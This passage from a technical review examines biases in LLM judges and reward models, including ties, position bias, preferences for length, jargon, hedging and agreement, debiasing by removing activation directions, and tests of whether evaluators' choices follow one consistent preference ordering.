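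Rerunning the same pairs with a tie allowed would test whether a judge picks a slot only to express indifference. If it does, the pairs in which one slot won twice should become ties, and the remaining verdicts should show no slot preference. Existing results suggest otherwise for some judges. Nemotron could have called a tie but named a winner in more than half of its comparisons between an answer and itself, and Llama-3.1-8B almost always picked the same slot twice when the answers were equally good. These judges could still be indifferent, because weaker models may not have learned to use the tie option.

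Qwen2.5-32B did use the tie option, and called many more ties under the strict prompt than under the neutral one. Its rate of correct choices fell from 87% to 46% with the answers in one order and from 78% to 72% in the other, so the gap between the orders grew and changed direction. The gap should have shrunk if these ties had only replaced choices of a slot made when the model had no preference. However, Usami and colleagues could not rule out that the sequence of trials or changes in the serving system contributed.

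A tester could also tell the judge to pick the second answer whenever the two are equally good. If the judge had been picking the first answer only to break ties, it should now pick the second in those pairs and keep its other verdicts. A judge that rates the first answer higher would have no reason to switch.

Even if the indifference account is right, choosing an answer by its slot can still be a mistake. A judge may be indifferent because the answers are equally good or because it missed the difference, and we can tell which only by testing it on a pair with a known winner. On this account, Gemma 2's reversal rate of 78.8% would mean that it was indifferent between most pairs of answers from four different model families, which would make it an insensitive judge of quality rather than a biased one.

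### What a tie option gains and costs

A tester can estimate how often an evaluator is indifferent by offering a tie option, but not from forced choices. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, estimates of the share of ties became accurate when evaluators could report ties. When the simulation turned each tie into a random choice, the estimates were still about ten percentage points too low after 1,000 comparisons.

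When ties are allowed, each judge also applies its own criterion for how much evidence it needs to name a winner. Awuni and colleagues dropped the model Falcon 40B partly because it called a tie 88.5% of the time, while their other judges averaged 3.4%. In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges called ties far less often than people did. Human annotators called a tie in 94.6% of safety comparisons. In the Yoruba safety comparisons, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models almost always named a winner and agreed with the annotators only 6% of the time.

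Judges may also consistently prefer one answer when they rate both almost equally. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used pairs of strong answers that the same judges also rated separately on a ten-point scale. The two ratings differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, but repeated verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict only 13.6% of the time on average. This consistency may come from slot bias or from real differences too small for the rating scale to capture.

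When an evaluator must choose one answer, ties for the top score make its choice less reliable. Gondara and colleagues asked judges to accept or reject each answer separately and found that two or more answers tied for the top score in 77–78% of prompts, so the tie had to be broken at random. When judges scored answers from 0 to 100, ties occurred in 40–47% of prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pick matched one of GPT-4's top-rated answers 50.5% of the time with accept-or-reject verdicts and 60.7% with the 0–100 scale, compared with 35.7% for random picks.

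Whether a judge should call more ties depends on how bad a tie is compared with a wrong choice. On the 102 questions, Qwen2.5-32B gave 18 fewer wrong or invalid verdicts with the strict prompt, but 66 more ties. The strict prompt is therefore better only if a tie is less than 27% (18/66) as bad as a wrong choice. This could be true if a person reviews every tie. If a coin flip settles the ties, each is half as bad as a wrong choice on average, and the strict prompt leads to about 50 mistakes instead of 35.

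## Which features do evaluators favour, and how much quality will they give up for them?

Null pairs show which features an evaluator favours when quality is equal. Most pairs of answers differ in both features and quality, so a developer also needs to know how much worse an answer can be and still be chosen because it has a favoured feature. Researchers have measured preferences for length, lists, jargon, flattery, confidence and many other features, but few have measured how large a difference in quality these preferences can outweigh.

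### Five features compared with human votes

Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewritten pairs to compare evaluators with people on five features. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the answers. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the answers in each pair, and three people voted on each pair. The judges and the people could call a tie, so the choice was forced only for the reward models.

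| Feature | Reward models chose the answer with more of it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | far less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement with the user | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

On average, the reward models chose a different answer from the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The LLM judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time and differed most from people on length and vagueness.

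Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. The study's agreement figures imply that all three voters agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs but only 16% of the length pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had voted by coin flip. A reward model can also choose a feature as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual pairs. Reward models and people chose responses that agreed with the user at similar overall rates, but the models went against the human majority in 40.6% of pairs.

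Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer was a list, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. People mostly rejected jargon in the rewritten pairs, perhaps because it stood out more there than in ordinary pairs, where the answers also differ in other ways.

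The team then tried to remove the preferences by retraining. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original winner. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for jargon (17.0 points) and vagueness (22.7 points) were clearly larger than chance. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and for agreement with the user, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. New labels can therefore weaken a preference, but the experiment does not show that the old labels created it.

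### Newer reward models can penalise length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent scalar reward models and an older one, DeBERTa, on grade-school maths problems. They paired a wrong answer first with a correct answer of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An evaluator that ignored length would be equally accurate on both pairings.

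| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Padded, after removing a "length direction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but it chose the correct answer when that was the longer one. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was longer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the old preference for length.

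The same four models still tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. This is consistent with the maths result, because longer answers on that benchmark may be better. The penalty may also be limited to tasks like maths, where extra explanation adds little to a correct solution.

All five models penalised hedging. Starting the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy against a plainly stated wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice maths questions, the models chose the hedged correct answer only 25% to 47% of the time, so the hedge outweighed correctness. The penalty was smaller elsewhere. On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong options, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the hedged correct answer 78% of the time.

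A scalar reward model has no position bias between answers, but the order of options inside a prompt can still affect its scores. Fein and colleagues tested this by listing four possible answers in a sentence after the question. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on maths differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but order made no difference on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models leaned towards the first.

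### Which biases a linear correction removes

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the models without retraining them. For length, they averaged a reward model's internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. For a new answer with activations h, the corrected activations are

h − (p·h)p

This correction removes the component of h along p, and the model's final layer then scores what is left. It recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models. A similar correction brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero. Corrections for position helped only some models. None of these changes lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than about one point.

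The method failed for agreement with the user. On questions they otherwise got right, reward models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing an "agreement direction" lowered this rate for Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered the rate at which the model accepted correct suggestions on questions it otherwise got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Users are often right, so agreement with them is some evidence of correctness, and one direction in the network apparently represents both.

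### Length bias in LLM judges depends on what the extra words say

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, found that LLM judges favoured long answers and ones with specific details, such as citations and numbers, even when those answers were wrong. Length began to affect one judge they trained when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one.

Later studies suggest that judges respond more to apparent substance than to length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration to a plain one with the same content. Obvious filler made an answer less likely to win. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias of only 0.010 for the same model on MT-Bench, though this was the highest of the 21 judges. That figure comes from a single grading prompt and a fixed formula based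 on length differences, and the paper warns against generalising from it.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on padding and useful length separately. Three favoured padded answers, a Claude model leaned slightly against them, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off, all five chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. A test with only padded answers would not show that the Claude model and GPT-4o favour longer answers when the extra length adds content.

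An evaluator may reward or penalise a feature, so a tester should add it to the better answer in some pairs and to the worse one in others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* did this for padding, fake citations and emotional tone. The study compared seven LLM judges with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. If only the worse answers had been given that tone, this penalty would have looked like good judgment. The LLM judges from 2026 were less biased than the decision models.

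### Values and stereotypes

A reward model can also favour some values over others. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models had the same leanings before reward training.

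Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both families on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset. Yet the gap remained large in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

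In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models for social biases. In one test, a model scored a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a text. Skywork-8B chose the anti-stereotype 36% of the time for gender and 42% for occupations, but 57% for race and 60% for religion. These opposite leanings nearly cancelled out, so the model looked neutral overall, with a rate of 49%.

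Among the 24 models with RewardBench scores, higher-scoring models tended to avoid stereotypes more for race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not for gender (−0.37, which could be chance). The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models from the same base family, so they may reflect the choice of base model. Results also differed between tests of gender bias. ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between male and female pronouns but chose gender stereotypes about two-thirds of the time.

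Evaluators can give up relevance to avoid stereotypes. InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. This fell to about 13% when the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text, so the preference depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

### Why a preference rate is not a size of bias

Suppose two evaluators have no slot bias or lapses, and both have a preference for length, γ, of 0.6 per doubling. If two answers are equally good and one is twice as long, each evaluator picks the longer one σ(0.6), or 65%, of the time. The evaluators differ only in their sensitivity to quality, β, measured per satisfied requirement.

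| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| β per requirement | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Chooses the longer of two equally good answers | 65% | 65% |
| Requirements that a doubling of length offsets, γ/β | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chooses an answer that is twice as long but misses one more requirement | 35% | 57% |

The two evaluators have the same preference rate, but evaluator B gives up four times as much quality for the same extra length. A lower preference rate also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator gives up less quality. An evaluator with a γ of 0.15 and a β of 0.3 would choose the longer answer only 54% of the time, but doubling the length would still offset half a requirement.

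To calculate how much quality an evaluator will give up for a feature, a study has to vary both by known amounts. Bharadwaj and colleagues varied only the features, so their results are rates. Usami and colleagues used requirement ladders that varied quality but kept length nearly constant, so their results can be used to estimate β, the effect of quality, but not γ, the effect of length. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report choice rates as log odds, and Christian and colleagues report word ranks. Neither measure is tied to a scale of quality.

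Some rates depend heavily on the test pairs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* measures the share of verdicts that change when a feature is added. In most of its tests, the decision models' probabilities show that the changed verdicts were mainly uncertain ones, so the same bias would change fewer verdicts on easier pairs. Awuni and colleagues found that a common measure of how much LLM judges favour their own model family correlated at 0.95 with the quality of that family's answers. After correcting for this, they estimated that the judges' own family had an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

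The maths results from Fein and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how length trades off against quality, if being correct counts as one unit of quality. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracies of 81.2% and 56.2% in the two conditions correspond to log odds of 1.46 and 0.25. Between the conditions, the correct answer went from slightly shorter than the wrong answer to 2.6 times as long, an increase of 1.48 doublings. Fitting the graded model gives β = 1.38 and γ = −0.82 per doubling. Each doubling therefore cancels about 0.6 of the advantage of being correct, and the model would choose the wrong answer half the time when the correct answer was about 3.2 times as long as the wrong one.

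For the three Skywork models, doubling an incorrect answer's length cancels 0.23 to 0.34 of a correct answer's advantage. For DeBERTa, doubling the length offsets about 12 times that advantage, mainly because the model's β is close to zero. These estimates use average lengths and assume that padding changed nothing else about the answers.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* has a better design for this purpose, though it tested only LLM judges. Each answer had a fixed number of statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. The researchers added elaboration independently of quality. However, their model estimates a separate quality θ for every answer from the judge's choices, and as mentioned earlier, choices alone cannot separate quality from bias. The reason is that if x is 1 for elaborated answers and 0 for plain ones, and c is the bias towards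 elaboration, then for any δ

(θ + δx) + (c − δ)x = θ + cx

Any value of c can therefore fit the choices equally well. The published coefficients, such as +1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, depend on a prior assumption that elaboration is unrelated to quality. The experiment was designed to make this true, but it may not be true of ordinary answers. Measuring quality by the known number of true and false statements would remove the need for this assumption.

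*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends adding a length term to a Bradley-Terry model of judges' choices. The model estimates one ability for each AI system instead of one quality for each answer, so the data can determine the length coefficient. But the coefficient measures bias only if a system's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

### When people share the preference

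Whether a preference counts as bias depends on the standard. The reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose lists about 90% of the time. This is a strong bias if the rewritten answers were equally good, but not if the standard is human preference, because people chose lists about as often. The models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to neutral by the first standard but well above the 20.9% rate at which people chose it. If jargon makes an answer harder to understand, an evaluator that is indifferent to it is missing a difference in quality.

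Human votes are a sensible baseline for predicting what users will like, but they are less suitable if users like something the developer doesn't want to encourage, such as flattery. Preference labels can also conflict with a written rule meant to guide them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. This reward model had learned correctly from its labels but was biased when judged against the constitution. The researchers also fitted a version that could not give undesirable behaviours a positive weight.

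A normative standard defines what an evaluator should prefer, regardless of how people vote. For hedging, Fein and colleagues ranked a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. People might still vote for a direct wrong answer over a hedged correct one, particularly if they can't check the facts. An evaluator that copied those votes would match the human baseline but fail to meet the normative standard.

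Normative standards can also be too crude. A rule that length should never affect the score would penalise evaluators for rewarding detail that a user wanted. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which two methods for removing length bias from reward models each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

*BiasReducer* (2026) prompts a language model to flag length only if the answer is much longer than the request warrants, agreement only if the user's view is wrong or unsupported, and confidence only if it goes beyond the evidence given. This standard depends on the request, but a language model judges what each request warrants, so its own preferences for length, agreement or confidence can affect which answers it flags.

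## Do an evaluator's choices come from one stable preference function?

A statement such as "each doubling in length cancels 0.6 of the advantage of being correct" makes sense only if the evaluator trades length against correctness at the same rate everywhere. The fitted curves assume that each answer has a single value for the evaluator, regardless of how the prompt is worded or which answer it is compared with. They also assume that the noise in one answer's value is independent of the noise in another's. In tests, prompted language models often violate these assumptions. Scalar reward models pass the standard test automatically, so they need different tests.

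### What a single function predicts

Suppose an evaluator picks A over B with probability F(θ_A − θ_B), where θ is an answer's value and F is any curve that rises with the difference and equals one half at zero. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then θ_A ≥ θ_B ≥ θ_C. The difference in value between A and C is the sum of the A–B and B–C differences, so it is at least as large as each of them. Since F rises with the difference, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity.

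For example, suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time.

| A beats C | What it means |
|---|---|
| 90% | The Bradley-Terry prediction |
| 80% | The lowest rate that a single function allows |
| 60% | A violation, although the majority choices still rank A, B, C |
| 40% | A violation in which the majority choices form a cycle |

A biased evaluator can still satisfy the condition, which tests whether its choices are consistent, not whether they are good. In the graded model, an answer's quality and features add up to one number, βq + γf, so an evaluator that always picks the longer answer is transitive. An evaluator with a constant slot bias also satisfies the condition if the tester averages over the two orders, because the averaged curve still rises with the difference in value.

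Correlated noise can break the condition even when there is only one ordering. Suppose A and B are the same notice to residents, except that A includes a telephone number, and C is a differently written notice exactly as good as B. Because A and B share nearly all their text, most of the noise cancels when an evaluator compares them. If A is worth 0.2 more than B, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 between A and B but 1.41 between either of them and C, then A beats B 98% of the time, B beats C 50% of the time, and A beats C only 56% of the time. A test set that mixes lightly edited copies with independently written answers would produce many such violations.

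### Seven language models that compared fifty items

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this condition. Seven open-weight language models chose which of two jokes is funnier, which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on moral dilemmas. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs several times in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions. The models were prompted to make these choices, and only the jokes task resembles judging written answers.

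The researchers ranked the items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against all the others. For every three items i, j and k in that order, they calculated the deficit

max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0)

where p_ij is the rate at which i beats j. In the 60% row above, the deficit is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. They then averaged the deficits over all sets of three.

An evaluator with a single preference function would also show some deficit, because observed rates vary by chance. To find out how much, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve in which the win rate depends only on the gap in Borda count and never falls as the gap grows. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and compared the simulated deficits with the real one. The real deficit was significantly larger for nearly every model and task.

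In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Mixing four wordings could have caused such conflicts, so the team repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess deficit remained in all eight for every model and task, but with this much data, even a trivial departure from a single function is statistically significant. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

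Fixing the order is also an imperfect control. If the item earlier in the list always takes the first slot, a slot bias favors it over later items, which can violate the condition by itself. The separate conditions have this problem, though each uses a single wording. Pooling the data averages out slot bias but mixes the wordings. A critic could therefore dismiss both results, but only by attributing the pooled one to wording and the separate ones to slot bias. A test with one wording and averaged orders would avoid both problems.

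### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from several orderings, each consistent in itself. Their model gives the probability of choosing i over j as

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

Here π_k is the share of choices that follow ordering k, and θ_ik is the value of item i in that ordering. The share of coin flips, α_k, plays the same role as the lapse rate λ in the graded model. With one ordering, this is a Bradley-Terry model with lapses.

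The table shows the effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k). The fit allowed at most five orderings. Two equally common orderings count as 2, and a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. A dagger marks fits that did not converge well.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
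| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The orderings sometimes look like competing values. On the Moral Machine, human choices split into a main ordering that favors children and pregnant women (59% of choices), another that favors people of high status (26%), and a minor third. Gemma 4 31B followed a single ordering, close to the main human one. On factual questions, several orderings look more like confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 3rd in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one.

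The mixture model needed only one ordering in 8 of the 28 cases, yet the deficit test rejected a single preference function in those cases too. One of them, OLMo on half-lives, had an excess deficit of 0.077, among the five largest in the study. Something other than a mixture of orderings must have caused at least some of the violations, possibly slot bias or correlated noise. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish correlated noise from multiple orderings. In simulations, the model also recovered the true orderings less well when there were five, so counts near 5 are the least reliable.

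Predicting new choices gives better evidence for the mixture. The team left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture and the single ordering to the rest, and predicted the choices on the pairs left out. The mixture predicted at least as well as the single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. On jokes it gained little or nothing, even though the fitted mixture had more than one ordering for five of the seven models. A high count in the table is therefore weak evidence of several orderings unless the mixture also predicts better.

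### Cycles among LLM judges

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether two LLM judges each had transitive preferences when comparing three AI systems' answers to the same instruction. They calculated each preference from the probabilities the judge gave to the two possible verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers.

| Systems compared | Non-transitive, GPT-4-Turbo | Non-transitive, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
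|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best system clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Worst system clearly behind, other two close | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance, since deciding all three comparisons by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Slot bias affected at least one of its three comparisons on over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's conflicts were also more common where slot bias was stronger, but some occurred on instructions where swapping the answers never changed its preference.

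A judge that used a single quality scale but had small quirks in how it read each pair would also produce more conflicts among similar systems, because a quirk can reverse a preference only when the quality gap is small. The trend therefore doesn't show that GPT-4-Turbo had several standards of quality, though it does show that one number per answer cannot reproduce all its verdicts. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that newer judges also produced cycles when comparing long answers to questions, in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

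Some apparent violations of transitivity come from ties. Suppose a judge can detect a difference of two facts between notices, but not a difference of one. It will call notices with eight and seven facts equal, and notices with seven and six facts equal, but prefer eight facts to six. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this pattern as inconsistent because it treats equality as transitive. In psychophysics, the same pattern is the ordinary result of having a threshold for detecting differences on a single scale. Reports of intransitivity should therefore separate true cycles from patterns that involve ties.

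In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a judge to give fewer conflicting verdicts. They collected verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max on answers from 14 systems and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers were swapped. Wherever the verdicts on a question conflicted, they ranked the answers by number of wins and dropped the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which removed about 20% of the data. They then trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on the remaining verdicts.

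The share of answers involved in conflicts fell from 64.3% with the full data to 50.5% with the filtered data. Removing a random 20% had little effect, so the improvement came from which data was removed. But agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The judge became more consistent but not much more accurate, which can happen because dropping verdicts that conflict with the majority also drops correct verdicts wherever the majority is wrong.

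### Where a scalar reward model can be unstable

A scalar reward model's preferences cannot form a cycle on a fixed prompt. If it scores A above B and B above C, it scores A above C, because the scores are ordinary numbers. It would pass any transitivity test on that prompt even if its scores were random.

A reward model's choices can form a cycle across prompts even when it ranks answers consistently within each prompt. Suppose a tester compares plain, detailed and friendly answers. On a third of the prompts, the reward model ranks them plain, detailed, friendly; on another third, detailed, friendly, plain; and on the rest, friendly, plain, detailed. Plain then beats detailed, detailed beats friendly, and friendly beats plain, each on two-thirds of prompts. No fixed set of values, one per style, can produce these rates. The 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox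 with voters in place of prompts.

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning is a more direct test. *RMGAP* gave evaluators three equivalent versions of each prompt and checked whether each evaluator ranked the same four answers the same way every time. The measure is strict, since one swap between two nearly equal answers counts as a failure. Scalar reward models tended to combine accuracy with consistency better than generative ones, which showed a clearer trade-off between the two.

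*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of framing. Ten scalar reward models scored every entry in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 words and fragments, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" They then scored the same entries as answers to a question about the worst thing. If the scores reflected only how good each thing is, the second ranking would reverse the first. Instead, many entries scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

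Much of this is reasonable, because a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either question. But the models' sensitivity also changed with the question. With the positive question, the scores separated positive words from one another more sharply than they separated negative words. With the negative question, this pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. A reward model's sensitivity measured with one framing may therefore not hold for another.

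In the later study of value words, Christian and colleagues used 27 positive and 27 negative versions of such questions. If Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models really differ in values, the difference in their rankings should reverse when the question is negative. It did for words about achievement, but for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity it went the same way under both framings. A model that ranks "authority" higher as both the best and the worst thing may be scoring the word higher regardless of the question.

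### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models with similar benchmark scores can rank the same items quite differently, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues had the ten models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts as answers to the question of which is the greatest ever. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. The models' average correlation with rankings from a website where people vote on the same items was 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, while one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

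The models also differed in what they scored lowest. For the "greatest thing" question, one model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words about violence, while another from the same developer gave them mostly to code fragments. One-word answers are unlike the text that reward models usually score, so these figures probably overstate disagreement on ordinary answers.

Reward models that disagree with each other may each still apply a stable preference function. But pooling their choices mixes those functions together. The human labels used in training may be a mixture too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person gave on similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these comparisons. Some of these differences may be justified,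 because answers to similar prompts can differ in quality.

### How a mixture misleads a fitted curve

Suppose an evaluator rewards polite padding as much as two extra facts on half of the prompts and penalises it by the same amount on the other half. Let x be the number of facts by which the padded answer is better. The evaluator picks the padded answer with probability Φ(2(x + 2)) on the first half and Φ(2(x − 2)) on the second. Both curves are steep, with a threshold of only 0.34 facts when each is measured from its own point of subjective equality.

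A tester who doesn't know about the two kinds of prompt sees their average:

| x | Padding favoured | Padding penalised | Average | Best single curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 0% | 49% | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 69% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 93% |

The average stays near 50% from −1 to 1, as if the evaluator could not tell the answers apart. The last column shows the curve Φ(0.49x), the best fit to equal numbers of trials at every whole number from −4 to 4. Its threshold is 1.4 facts, four times the true threshold, and its point of subjective equality is zero. The tester would report that the evaluator is insensitive and unbiased, although it is sensitive and strongly biased on every prompt.

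Real evaluators may come close to this. Skywork-8B, for example, looked neutral towards stereotypes overall because opposite leanings on different topics cancelled out. The newer reward models that penalised padding in maths answers also tended to score longer answers higher on a general benchmark.

### Checks that expose a mixture

Fitting a separate curve for each kind of prompt would reveal the two halves, provided the tester has recorded the feature that distinguishes them. Task, topic, language and wording are obvious candidates. A tester who finds a split by searching through many groupings should confirm it on new prompts, since some groups will differ by chance.

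The tester can compare the fitted curve with the observed rates without using groups. In the example, the single curve predicts 69% at x = 1, but the observed rate would be about 51%. With 100 independent trials at that level, the 18-point difference is nearly four standard errors. The tester needs several levels near zero to detect this difference, which is another reason to prefer a fixed grid to a short staircase.

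A flat stretch in the middle doesn't prove a mixture, because an evaluator that guesses whenever two answers are close would produce one too. To distinguish the two, the tester can build two different null pairs for the same prompt, each with one padded answer, and balance which slot the padded answer appears in. An evaluator that guesses will choose the padded answer in both pairs or in neither about half the time. The evaluator in the example will do so almost every time, because its leaning depends on the prompt. Repeating an identical pair would not work for a scalar reward model.

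This check would miss an LLM judge that switches standards between calls, as in the mixture model of Chawla and colleagues, because its choices on repeated calls with the same prompt could look like guesses. The tester would instead have to look for violations across many linked pairs.

Adding curves to a model never worsens its best fit to the original data, so testing predictions on held-out data guards against mistaking noise for structure. Researchers who study animal perception use this test for a similar problem. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* describes mice that switched between several performance states during a two-choice task. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* used predictions of held-out sessions to decide how many such states to include in a model. Someone testing an evaluator should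 hold out whole prompts, because fitting the model to other pairs from the same prompt would make prediction too easy.

### When one function is still a useful summary

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that inconsistency matters less than it seems if the goal is to rank texts. They had six LLM judges compare pairs from 200 school reading passages and pairs from 200 student essays, with known human ratings. No judge produced a strict cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Almost all the violations involved ties, and a verdict that changed when the order of the texts was swapped counted as a tie. Most of these changes happened when the two texts were close in quality. A single noisy scale would predict this pattern, and mistakes on such pairs hardly affect the ranking.

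Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs of reading passages when the two passages swapped order. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking, almost the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict in 78% of pairs. Across 12 combinations of judge and text, the accuracy of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on pairs that were far apart in quality, but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. With so few combinations, the weaker correlation is uncertain.

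Xu and colleagues also found that conflicts mostly disappeared when they averaged over all instructions. The average win rates among 20 AI systems contained no cycles. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons between all the systems gave a ranking that correlated at 0.96 with human votes, slightly higher than the ranking from comparing every system with one fixed opponent.

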